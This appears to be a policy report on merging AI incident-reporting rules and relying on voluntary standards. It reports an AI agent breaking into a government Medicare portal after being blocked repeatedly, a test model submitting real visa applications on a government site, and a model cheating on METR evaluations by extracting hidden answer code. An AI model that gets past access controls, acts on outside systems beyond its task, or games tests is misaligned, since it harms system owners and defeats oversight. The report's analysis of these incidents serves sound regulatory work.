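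The notice and the report are separate because they serve different people. The owner of a server needs a short warning that someone got in and how. The regulator needs an explanation, and 15 days gives the developer time to find one. The 72-hour limit would make California's rule much stricter, and some developers will object that they'd be sending guesses. The argument for speed is that attackers now move quickly. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports a claim by Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, that the time between detecting a software weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is roughly right, 72 hours is too long for some incidents, and a developer should tell the owner as soon as it can describe the weakness.

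The reporting period starts when the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by keeping an internal inquiry open. An auditor could use the company's messages to check when the period started, since an engineer who writes "I think it got into their server" has reasonable grounds.

Paragraph 5 does not specify whether a regulator may use a report to punish the company that sent it, because governments disagree too much on this to include it in a core duty. Governments should find an anonymised summary easier to accept, since it is close to what California already plans to publish.

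The stricter option is for states that want to learn from small failures. It does not include a shorter deadline, because that would require a developer to follow a separate reporting schedule for each market. The 30-day check is the least tested part of the draft. None of the laws in the table on the EU and California contains one, and it could be expensive.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It broke in at around 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

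OpenAI later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. The agent had also visited three other government sites, but the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called those visits normal access to public information.

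Nobody noticed the Medicare incident for weeks. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia by email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

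Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). But OpenAI had missed no legal deadline in Australia. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

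### Who would have had to tell whom

The dates below assume that OpenAI first knew of the incident on 12 August. It may have known slightly earlier, which would bring most of the deadlines forward. The dates for the draft clause also assume that Australia had joined.

| Rule | Who would have had to hear from OpenAI | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Australian law at the time | Nobody | None |
| California's SB 53 | Probably nobody; if the incident had qualified, the state's emergency office | 27 August |
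| EU AI Act and code | Probably nobody; if the incident had qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach, the AI Office | 17 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably nobody; if the incident had qualified, the state authority | 15 August |
| Draft clause, core duty | Services Australia and the Australian contact point | 15 August, with a full report by 27 August |
| Draft clause with the 30-day check | The same | 22 July, with a full report by 3 August |

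The incident fits none of California's four categories. Nobody died or was hurt, nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The remaining category, deception, applies only if the model deceives its own developer. The agent got past an Australian server's controls, but there is no public evidence that it misled OpenAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, even the much larger attack on Hugging Face did not meet the mandatory threshold.

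Even if the incident had qualified, the Australian government might not have heard about it. The emergency office may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, so a warning to Australia would have had to go through the US federal government.

The EU's position is less certain. Reading program files on a statistics server is hard to describe as serious harm to property, and the affected system was outside the EU. A cautious company might report anyway, and GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about Hugging Face. But a report to EU authorities would have helped Services Australia secure its server only if they had passed it on.

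Australia's federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. This suggests that a reporting duty could help by giving other agencies an official report to act on.

Under the draft, the break-in is plainly reportable because the agent entered a system without the owner's permission. The other three visits are not reportable if Marles's account of them is right. OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia 26 days earlier than it did. A staffed contact point should also have shortened the nine days it took to pass the news within the Australian government.

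The core duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI found the incident, because its deadline starts at discovery. Such a deadline has little effect on a company that doesn't look for incidents, and it gives companies some reason not to look. The 30-day check would have required OpenAI to examine the agent's records by 19 July and send its warning by 22 July, seven weeks before it did. It is unclear whether any company can check so many runs in a month, although software could do most of the sorting.

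Another case from 2026 shows a gap in the core definition. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, Hoefer reports, and the department said its systems were never compromised. The website was open to anyone, so the model arguably had permission to use it, and the core duty would probably not apply. A state that had chosen to collect near misses would still have received a report. Drafters could widen the core to include false submissions to public authorities, but they would need wording that doesn't also cover ordinary typing mistakes on web forms.

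### What merges and what does not

The form was easy to merge, and so were the deadlines once the draft separated a quick notice from a full report. In both cases governments want roughly the same thing and lose little by accepting someone else's version. California could even adopt a common form without a new state law. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rule, if the federal text is at least substantially equivalent and is meant to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. If the federal government published the common form and deadlines as guidance, California could designate that document and developers could file one report. But the provision covers only federal texts, so the state could not use it to accept the multilateral standard directly.

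Drafters can merge the definitions of an incident by combining the lists, but adopting the combined list would be a large commitment for each government. California would have to collect reports on individual injuries, which its legislature left out, and the EU would have to deal with deceptive models that have hurt nobody. Drafters could offer the categories as separate options, but developers would then have to work out which events count in which country before a 72-hour deadline.

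Governments disagree about the purpose of incident reports, most of all about whether they should lead to punishment. Australia has not yet decided. Its government accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident, several of which are quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. Another suggests protecting developers that disclose incidents promptly, and a third raises the possibility of a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The last two conflict, because a company that fears prosecution will have its lawyers read every report before it goes out. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty or set a start date. The government plans to introduce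 legislation in 2027, so a common text could still influence it.

Any merger of the existing rules would still leave gaps. Neither the EU nor California specifically requires a developer to warn the owner of a system its model has entered, or sets a date by which the developer must have looked for incidents. GovAI adds that the EU regime requires no independent investigation after a report, and that California's emergency office only has to review what developers send it. Drafters who had only compared the laws would have agreed on a deadline and a form, and OpenAI could have complied with both without telling Australia anything. The parts of the draft that would have helped Services Australia most, direct notice to the owner and the 30-day check, came from studying the incident.

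## Reviewing voluntary standards before a regulation relies on them

Several AI laws leave their details to documents that legislatures did not write. In the EU, a code of practice sets the number of days allowed for reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, but does not name any. Drafters of a multilateral text will also want to rely on voluntary standards, because these already exist and others have paid to develop them.

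A voluntary standard can be useful to the organisations that adopt it and still work poorly as law. Suppose a standard requires an organisation to decide for itself which AI incidents are serious, report those, and review its criteria every year. This helps a careful company because someone has to set the criteria and write them down. But a careless company can set the criteria so high that it never files a report, and still comply fully. This does little harm while the standard is voluntary. Once a law accepts the standard as proof of compliance, the careless company has a legal defence for not reporting.

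Before a regulation relies on a voluntary standard, a review must establish whom the standard protects, whether an outsider can check compliance, who wrote it, who can read it, and how later revisions to it would affect the regulation.

### Whom the standard protects

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a definition taken from ISO's general risk management guidance. The objectives are those of the organisation using the standard. The EU's AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

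The same problem can rank very differently under the two definitions. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants and hardly any of them ever find out, the risk to the applicants is large, but the risk to the vendor's objectives may be small.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, partly corrects this by requiring an organisation to assess the consequences of its systems for individuals and societies. But the organisation still sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. A certificate shows that the organisation has an orderly way of making these decisions, and a buyer could easily mistake it for evidence that the product is safe.

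The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, compared the international standards with the AI Act in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It also found that the international work mostly addressed organisations and their goals. The Act needed standards about particular AI systems and the risks they pose to individuals, with requirements clear enough to verify. The European committees have therefore been writing their own standards on risk and quality management instead of simply adopting the ISO texts.

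### Whether an outsider can check compliance

ISO/IEC 23894 contains only recommendations, so nobody can fail to comply with it. A law that cited it as a condition would have to change each "should" to "shall". ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, but for the most part its auditors can confirm only that the company has a policy, a responsible manager and a record of its assessments.

Working Party 6, the group within UNECE that deals with product regulation, is blunt about the limits of this. In 2024 it adopted a common regulatory arrangement, a voluntary framework that government agencies can use to bring their product rules closer together. UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) states that no standard can describe what an AI system does well enough for compliance to prove the product safe. One reason is that assessors cannot look inside the system.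 The arrangement therefore adds a procedure for testing:

1. Identify the hazards that could cause harm while the system is running.
2. List the situations the system may face, and work out which hazards can occur in each.
3. Estimate how severe and how frequent they would be.
4. Test the most probable and the most dangerous situations, and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

An independent assessor would probably evaluate high-risk products, while suppliers could declare the conformity of limited-risk products themselves. The suggested content of the supplier's declaration is less convincing. The declaration would refer to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that sets no requirements, and to the OECD's recommendation on AI, a set of principles. It would be very hard to prove that a supplier had falsely declared conformity with either.

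The arrangement lists 42001 and 23894 among the standards that may be applied, though its procedure for testing is more useful to a drafter than the list. It excludes autonomous vehicles and weapons, but its definitions cover generative AI sold as an online service. Agencies that support the arrangement can sign a declaration, which UNECE says contains no binding commitments. Pilot projects on medical devices, electrical appliances and toys may follow.

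### Who wrote it

In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for developing international standards:

- **Transparency.** The body publishes its work programme and drafts, and leaves time for comments.
- **Openness.** Relevant bodies from every WTO member can take part on equal terms.
- **Impartiality and consensus.** The procedure favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
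- **Effectiveness and relevance.** The standard responds to regulatory needs, markets and scientific developments, and does not distort trade.
- **Coherence.** The body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards.
- **Development dimension.** Developing countries get practical help to participate.

Weiss (2016) concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, regardless of which body ran that process. He was writing for ASTM, an American standards body with a commercial interest in that reading, since its committees consist of individual experts and companies instead of national delegations. But the text of the decision supports him, and it would let a new AI body qualify without belonging to ISO.

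Almost all the principles concern procedure, so a committee could follow every one and still publish a standard that protects nobody. A regulator who checks only procedure has therefore done perhaps half of the review. The regulator also learns little from formal openness about who could afford to attend the meetings.

### Who can read it

ISO and IEC sell their standards, which is awkward when a standard helps define a legal duty. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards that supported EU rules on toys and chemicals. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright and it saw no overriding public interest in disclosure.

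The EU's General Court sided with the Commission, but the Court of Justice overturned its judgment on 5 March 2024 (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, 2024). According to Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?*, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity become part of EU law once the EU incorporates them, so people must be able to read them free of charge.

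The case concerned a request for documents, and the court did not abolish copyright in standards, but its reasoning is still relevant to an AI treaty. If a state punishes a developer for breaching a clause, the developer, its customers and the people it may have harmed all need to know what the clause requires. A multilateral text that cites an ISO standard should come with an agreement on who pays for public access, since standards bodies will reasonably want compensation for lost sales. The problem is funding, as ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, already publishes its standards free of charge.

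### Which edition the law cites

A law can cite either one fixed edition of a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, or whatever edition is current. With a fixed edition, legislators know what they are approving. But if ISO publishes a better edition in 2028, companies still have to satisfy the old one until somebody amends the law, and auditors may stop training people to assess the old edition.

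Citing the current edition solves this problem but creates a worse one. A private committee could then change the law in thirty countries by deleting a requirement, without any government's approval, which some constitutions would not allow.

The EU found a workable compromise for company accounts. Since 2005 its listed companies have had to use international accounting standards, but each new or amended standard becomes EU law only after the EU adopts it. In 2004 the EU adopted the standard on financial instruments but left out parts it disliked. The drawback was that the European version then differed from the international one.

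Drafters often forget to specify which version of a standard they are citing. UNECE's arrangement encourages anyone who cites the arrangement to give its version number, yet its own list of standards includes ISO/IEC 42001 without a year.

### Securities regulators and the accounting standards

In 2000, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) completed what may be the most thorough public review of a private rulebook. It reviewed the company accounting standards written by the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), a private body. If foreign regulators accepted these standards, a company that wanted to sell shares abroad could avoid preparing several sets of accounts.

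Early on, in 1993, IOSCO sent the IASC a list of the components of an acceptable set of standards. A year later it reviewed the existing standards and sorted the problems into those the IASC had to solve before any endorsement, those that individual countries could deal with themselves, and improvements that could wait. In 1995 the two organisations agreed on a work programme covering 12 areas. IOSCO then attended the IASC's meetings without a vote and commented on drafts. Its working party and members wrote more than 700 pages of letters.

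The formal assessment began in January 1999 with more than 850 issues. According to IOSCO's *IASC Standards* (2000), representatives of 17 jurisdictions examined 30 standards and dropped every issue that the final texts had adequately addressed. Six standards had no outstanding issues, and six more had one each. For the rest, the regulators recorded how at least one jurisdiction expected to handle each issue.

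| Remedy | What the regulator requires or allows | Approximate number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | A note showing the result under a different accounting method | 20 |
| Disclosure | More detail than the standard demands | 50 |
| Interpretation | One particular reading, where the standard is unclear or offers a choice | 50 |
| Waiver | The company may ignore a requirement, in exceptional cases | 4 |

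One of the reconciliation issues concerned companies that sell a building and rent it back. Under the standard, a company that made a $10 million gain on such a sale could generally count the whole gain at once, provided the lease was an ordinary operating lease. A regulator that disapproved could still accept the standard but require a note showing what profit would have been under the regulator's preferred method.

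The regulators also objected to a clause that let a company leave out information likely to damage its position in a dispute. They accepted that leaving it out might sometimes be justified, but did not think the company and its auditor should decide this alone. AI laws raise the same issue. For example, SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the developers themselves first decide what to remove.

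IOSCO's *A Resolution on IASC Standards* (2000) recommended that members let foreign companies use the 30 standards, with these remedies where necessary. It covered only the editions that the regulators had read. Its immediate effect was modest. In Accountancy Age's *On restructuring IASC*, the IASC's secretary-general pointed out that IOSCO's major members other than the United States and Canada already accepted the standards without conditions, and that nothing would change in America until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acted. The SEC did not drop its demand for reconciliation until 2007, and then only for foreign companies that used the international standards unaltered.

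The United States was cautious about more than the wording of the accounting standards. The SEC's *Concept Release* (2000) argued that regulators should also judge them by how companies interpreted and applied them in practice. Proper application depended on competent auditors, quality control in audit firms around the world and active supervision. AI has very little of this. Even an excellent standard for testing frontier models would produce unreliable results if a few new firms did the testing and nobody inspected them.

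IOSCO's method suits AI well because it would let governments accept a standard for most purposes while listing the clauses that need more disclosure or a fixed interpretation. The process is likely to be slow, however. IOSCO's first report on the subject came out in 1989, eleven years before the resolution.

### Auditing the rules for ships

Shipping gives an example of a permanent review. Classification societies are private organisations that write detailed rules for building ships and inspect the ships built to those rules. Governments have relied on the rules for generations, but the International Maritime Organization (IMO) had no direct oversight of the structural rules until 2016.

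The IMO changed this for new oil tankers and bulk carriers at least 150 metres long. In 2010 it adopted goal-based standards and made them mandatory through SOLAS, the convention on safety at sea. The top layer sets goals, such as keeping a ship safe and environmentally friendly for its specified design life if its owner operates and maintains it properly. The next layer sets functional requirements, including a design life of at least 25 years and enough access to the inside of the structure for close inspection. The societies write the layer below, which contains the dimensions and calculations that a shipyard needs.

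Each classification society submits its rules, and a team of experts nominated by member states checks them against the functional requirements. The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee then decides whether the rules conform. In 2016 it confirmed the rules of all 12 societies that had applied, as the IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee confirm classification societies' ship construction rules for oil tankers* reports.

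The auditors had nevertheless found faults. According to an IMO circular, the committee gave its confirmation after considering the societies' plans for correcting them, so it accepted some corrections before they were made. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) spent 2016 on urgent rule changes and said that year that it aimed to comply fully by a later session of the committee. A follow-up audit in 2018 found two more non-conformities and made some observations common to the societies. IACS's *Corrective/Improvement Action Plans submitted in response to the findings identified* (2018) responded to these findings.

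IACS (2025) and IACS (2026) both report that one observation from the first audit was still open. The societies' rules rely on reference values that engineers calculated, and the auditors found no comparison of these values with experiments or with data from ships in service, although the audit standard called for one. IACS replied in November 2014 that its rules drew on experience from the successful operation of ships.

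The audits were also short of time. The committee twice postponed discussing them during the pandemic, and IACS's *Outcome of GBS workshop* (2022) records that auditors struggled in the time available to oversee rules that differed between societies. The latest cycle ended in 2025, and in May 2026 the committee again confirmed all the rules it had audited. One of the societies, the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, announced this in *Maritime Safety Committee confirms RS compliance with IMO Goal-Based Standards* (2026).

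The audits put specific defects on record and led to changes in the rules, neither of which had happened before, so the review is more than a rubber stamp. But the committee has apparently never refused confirmation, because a refusal would stop shipyards from using the society's rules for new tankers and so harm many people besides the society. The open observation matters more for AI than the delay suggests, because it concerns whether calculated safety corresponds to safety at sea. Auditors of an AI standard would face the same question about laboratory tests, with far less operating experience to draw on.

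### The AI standards on offer

The European harmonised standards should become the most legally important voluntary standards for AI, because they will carry a presumption of conformity. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025, but the committees missed that date. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first to reach public comment, in October 2025. The same month, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure, hoping to finish the main texts in the last quarter of 2026.

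These standards cover high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or medical devices, but mostly not frontier models. A multilateral group could still borrow their structure, which starts from legal requirements that protect the public and works down to engineering detail, as the ship rules do.

Singapore's proposal, the draft ISO/IEC 42119-8, is closer to what frontier regulation needs. It would standardise benchmarking, which scores a generative AI model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the aim of making results comparable between organisations and countries. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee considered the draft in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. Years of review and voting normally follow before ISO publishes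 a standard.

A regulation can more safely cite a standard on how to test than one on how to manage, because a testing standard leaves the most political decision, which results are acceptable, to the law. Regulators would have to remember to make that decision, though, since a developer can follow a testing method perfectly and still report an alarming result.

Unlike most governments, Britain supplied a text to a standards body. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, with 13 principles. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April, and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223, on which national standards organisations voted. Some of its provisions are easy to check, such as the requirement that developers release cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass to others. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file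 that lets the recipient tell whether anyone has altered the component on the way. The whole process took roughly a year, partly because security engineers already agreed on much of the subject.

| Text | What it covers | Who wrote it | Free to read | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI in an organisation | National delegations | No | That procedures exist and staff follow them |
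| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk | National delegations | No | Very little |
| Draft ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Methods for testing generative AI | National delegations, from a Singaporean proposal | Not as a draft | Whether a tester followed the method |
| EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | The UK government, then ETSI | Yes | Many of the specific measures |
| Developer safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities of a company's own models | The company | Yes | Only what the company discloses |
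| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Systemic risks of the most capable models | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Yes | A good deal for the AI Office, less for the public |

### From company frameworks to an official code

Developer safety frameworks contain the most specific material on catastrophic risk, but they do worst on almost every other question in the review. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. A framework usually lists dangerous capabilities, a threshold for each, tests for whether a model has reached it, and safeguards that apply if it has.

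Under a voluntary standard, the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. It can also make its promises conditional, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause may be sensible business policy, but it would be useless as a legal rule because the developer with the weakest safeguards could release all the others from their obligations.

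The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes papers that compare its members' practices on matters such as thresholds, capability tests and outside assessment. The papers help drafters see what several companies already consider feasible. They are weaker evidence of what is sufficient, because a trade body is unlikely to publish a recommendation that one of its main members rejects.

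The EU turned this company practice into something close to an official standard. The AI Act provides for a code of practice that covers general-purpose models until harmonised standards exist for them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning and his warnings about its risks.

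The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act had set 2 May 2025 as the date for a finished code, but the final version appeared on 10 July. On 1 August the Commission and the board of member states confirmed that the code was an adequate way to comply.

The safety chapter follows the companies' own structure closely. A signatory writes a framework, defines levels of risk in advance, tests its models against them and documents the results in a model report. The regulator's position changed, because the company now has to give the framework and the report to the AI Office, which can question them.

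The code also goes beyond most company policies on outside testing. Both the developer's own staff and independent evaluators must examine a model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified independent evaluator. To use the second exception, the developer must have searched properly, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days.

Other parts became weaker during drafting. Early drafts required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the March draft moved it to a list of further risks to consider. The final code names four risks that signatories must always address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider effects on fundamental rights, but they have more say over whether such effects count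 as systemic. They have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the code's roughly two dozen initial signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. The Act also binds companies that didn't sign, but they have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

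### Whether companies end up writing their own rules

Critics of the code, such as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, objected that model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could only send comments and ask questions in large online meetings. The complaint reflects a more general argument that companies prefer rules that cost them little and know which vague phrases will save them money. A regulator with fewer specialists may not notice those phrases, and the resulting text, though it looks like public law, then works like company policy.

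The companies' defenders reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge, because only the developer has trained the model, watched earlier versions fail and tried the proposed safeguard at scale. They argue that a committee of outsiders could easily require a test that doesn't work or a log that nobody can store.

The reply is right that drafters need evidence from companies, but the accounting review shows that drafters can take such evidence without handing over the decision. In that review, IOSCO let a private body write the standards, but it stated its needs beforehand, commented throughout and published a list of what it still rejected. Companies' technical knowledge of how often a safeguard fails gives them no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, such as whether one failure in a thousand is good enough.

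The companies also have gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI took 54 days to find out that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, even though it was technically better placed to notice than the Australians who owned the server. Governments have gained expertise through their AI institutes, so drafters in 2026 depend less on developers than they did in 2023.

The change to the discrimination clause fits the critics' account, but the drafting history does not prove that lobbying caused it, and some experts sincerely wanted a shorter list of extreme risks. The rule on outside evaluators fits that account badly, because few companies had bound themselves to anything as strict. A company's signature does not show whether the critics are right, since it may sign because the code is weak or because refusing would bring closer scrutiny from the AI Office.

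The ship rules suggest a better way to divide the work on a multilateral text than letting companies draft it or shutting them out. Governments would write the functional requirements for frontier models, for example that a developer must detect any unauthorised action by its agents on an outside system within a set number of days. Each developer would write its own procedures for meeting the requirements and submit them with its evidence. Auditors from several states would compare each submission with the requirements and publish their findings. The text would also need to set a deadline for resolving each finding and a consequence for missing it that is milder than a ban on the model, such as closer supervision or a limit on new uses. Otherwise a developer could answer, as the classification societies did, that experience has been good so far, and leave the finding open for a decade.

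## Finding the research that is missing

Auditors can compare a developer's procedures with a requirement only if somebody knows how to check the requirement. An auditor can read a company's messages to find out whether it reported an incident within 72 hours. It is much harder to establish whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the largest public experiment on the question ended without a clear answer.

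A research gap is a requirement in a draft text that nobody can yet check, for at least one of these reasons:

- Nobody has defined the property. A draft might require a model to be "controllable", a word that engineers and lawyers would probably read differently.
- Nobody has a way to measure it.
- Two competent laboratories measure it in the same model and get different results.
- Laboratories agree on the result, but nobody knows how it relates to harm outside the laboratory.

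The reason for a gap determines the next step. A committee can agree on a definition in a few meetings, but a trial in several laboratories takes months or years. No experiment can settle a disagreement about how much risk the public should accept.

### Grading a clause

Drafters could look for gaps by taking each clause through the same steps:

1. Split the clause until each part is simply true or false of a given model or company.
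2. For each part, write down the property, the test for it and the harm it should prevent.
3. Have two teams that share no staff run the test on the same model.
4. Compare the spread of their results with the limit in the clause.
5. Look for evidence that a worse result goes with more harm.

A clause is ready if it passes every step. It is usable for now if a test exists and gives regulators some information, but the results vary or are only loosely linked to harm. A bad result should then lead to a closer look at the model, but should not by itself decide whether the developer may release it. A clause is waiting for research if it has no test, or if the test supports opposite verdicts on the same model.

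Purely administrative clauses, such as the 72-hour deadline, go through quickly.

### How chemical regulators validate a test

For decades, governments that regulate chemicals have had to decide when to trust a test from a foreign laboratory. Most of them work through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires each participating government to accept a safety study from any other participant if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines now include more than 160 test methods. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry over €309 million a year, mainly because companies no longer repeat the same test for each market.

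The duty is binding, but it covers only accepting studies. If a Japanese laboratory tests a pesticide on fish, a regulator in another participating country must accept the study for its assessment. The regulator still decides which tests to require, what the result means and whether farmers may use the pesticide. A similar AI agreement could require a Dutch regulator to accept a British institute's test of a model, without requiring it to agree that the model is safe.

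Countries outside the OECD can join its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in two stages. A newcomer starts as a provisional participant, which must accept other countries' data from the outset. The OECD makes it a full participant after evaluating how it monitors its own laboratories. By 2020 seven non-members, including Argentina, Brazil and India, had completed this process, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*.

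Governments can afford to be this trusting because the OECD validates a method before it becomes a guideline. Its rules for doing so are in the OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005). The US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Research and Development (2024) describes the sequence roughly as follows:

1. The inventor of a test gets promising results, refines the method and writes a fixed procedure.
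2. Other laboratories try the procedure to see whether it works outside the one that invented it, and independent reviewers examine the results.
3. Several laboratories run a full trial, often called a ring trial. The organisers send them coded samples, so that staff do not know which chemical they are testing, and compare the results with reference data.
4. Independent reviewers look again and recommend for or against using the test in regulation.

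A single stage takes from one month to three years. Methods that worked well for their inventor sometimes fail in ring trials. For example, if the instruction is "rinse the cells", one laboratory might rinse harder than another. These failures are useful because they show which instructions the author left out.

Agreeing on how to validate was slow too. Experts accepted principles at a workshop in Sweden in 1996, but the OECD did not circulate a draft of the full guidance until 2001 and published the final version in 2005. In 2023, the OECD began a project to modernise the document, partly because newer methods include computer models and combinations of tests (EPA, 2025). ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a session at a 2026 toxicology congress, describes the revision as unfinished and promises clearer criteria for deciding when a method is ready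 to validate.

AI testing can't copy this timetable, because developers would replace a model several times before a trial of it ended. But drafters could validate the test procedure separately from the questions. A set of questions becomes useless once most models can answer all of them. Rules on how many attempts a model gets, who grades the answers and what counts as cheating should last longer, and a ring trial could test those rules.

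### Regulating hydrogen cars before the research was finished

Governments adopted UN Global Technical Regulation No. 13, on hydrogen vehicles, in June 2013 under the 1998 vehicle agreement, before the evidence was complete. The regulation covered what they could agree on and listed the remaining issues for a second phase.

The list in the regulation's preamble included heavier vehicles, hydrogen's tendency to make some metals brittle, and how storage tanks hold up under years of constant stress. Countries also had different crash tests, but the regulation set a common limit on the result and let each country keep its own test. The car could leak an average of no more than 118 litres of hydrogen a minute for up to an hour after the crash.

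The drafters set a cautious minimum burst pressure for tanks and agreed to revisit it. A new carbon-fibre tank had to withstand at least 225% of its normal working pressure before bursting, so a typical 700-bar tank had to hold 1,575 bar. The second phase, which governments adopted in June 2023, lowered the figure to 200%, or 1,400 bar, and extended the regulation to heavy vehicles.

Ten years is a long time between phases, but Toyota started selling a hydrogen car in Japan in December 2014, and waiting for the full text would have left the first generation of cars without a common rule. The arrangement worked because a national test or a wide margin of safety covered every gap, and because engineers had long experience with tanks of compressed gas. For some of the most dangerous AI capabilities, governments have neither national tests nor wide safety margins, so a gap in an AI text can leave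 nothing in force.

### How long a task a model can complete

The METR evaluation group tests frontier models for dangerous levels of autonomy. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

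| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. If a regulation had barred the release of models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the usual rule and failed under the other two. With a four-hour limit, it would have failed under all three, even at the lower end of each interval. A rough measurement can therefore be adequate for enforcing one limit but useless for another, which is why the grading procedure compares results with the limit in the clause.

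Part of the uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

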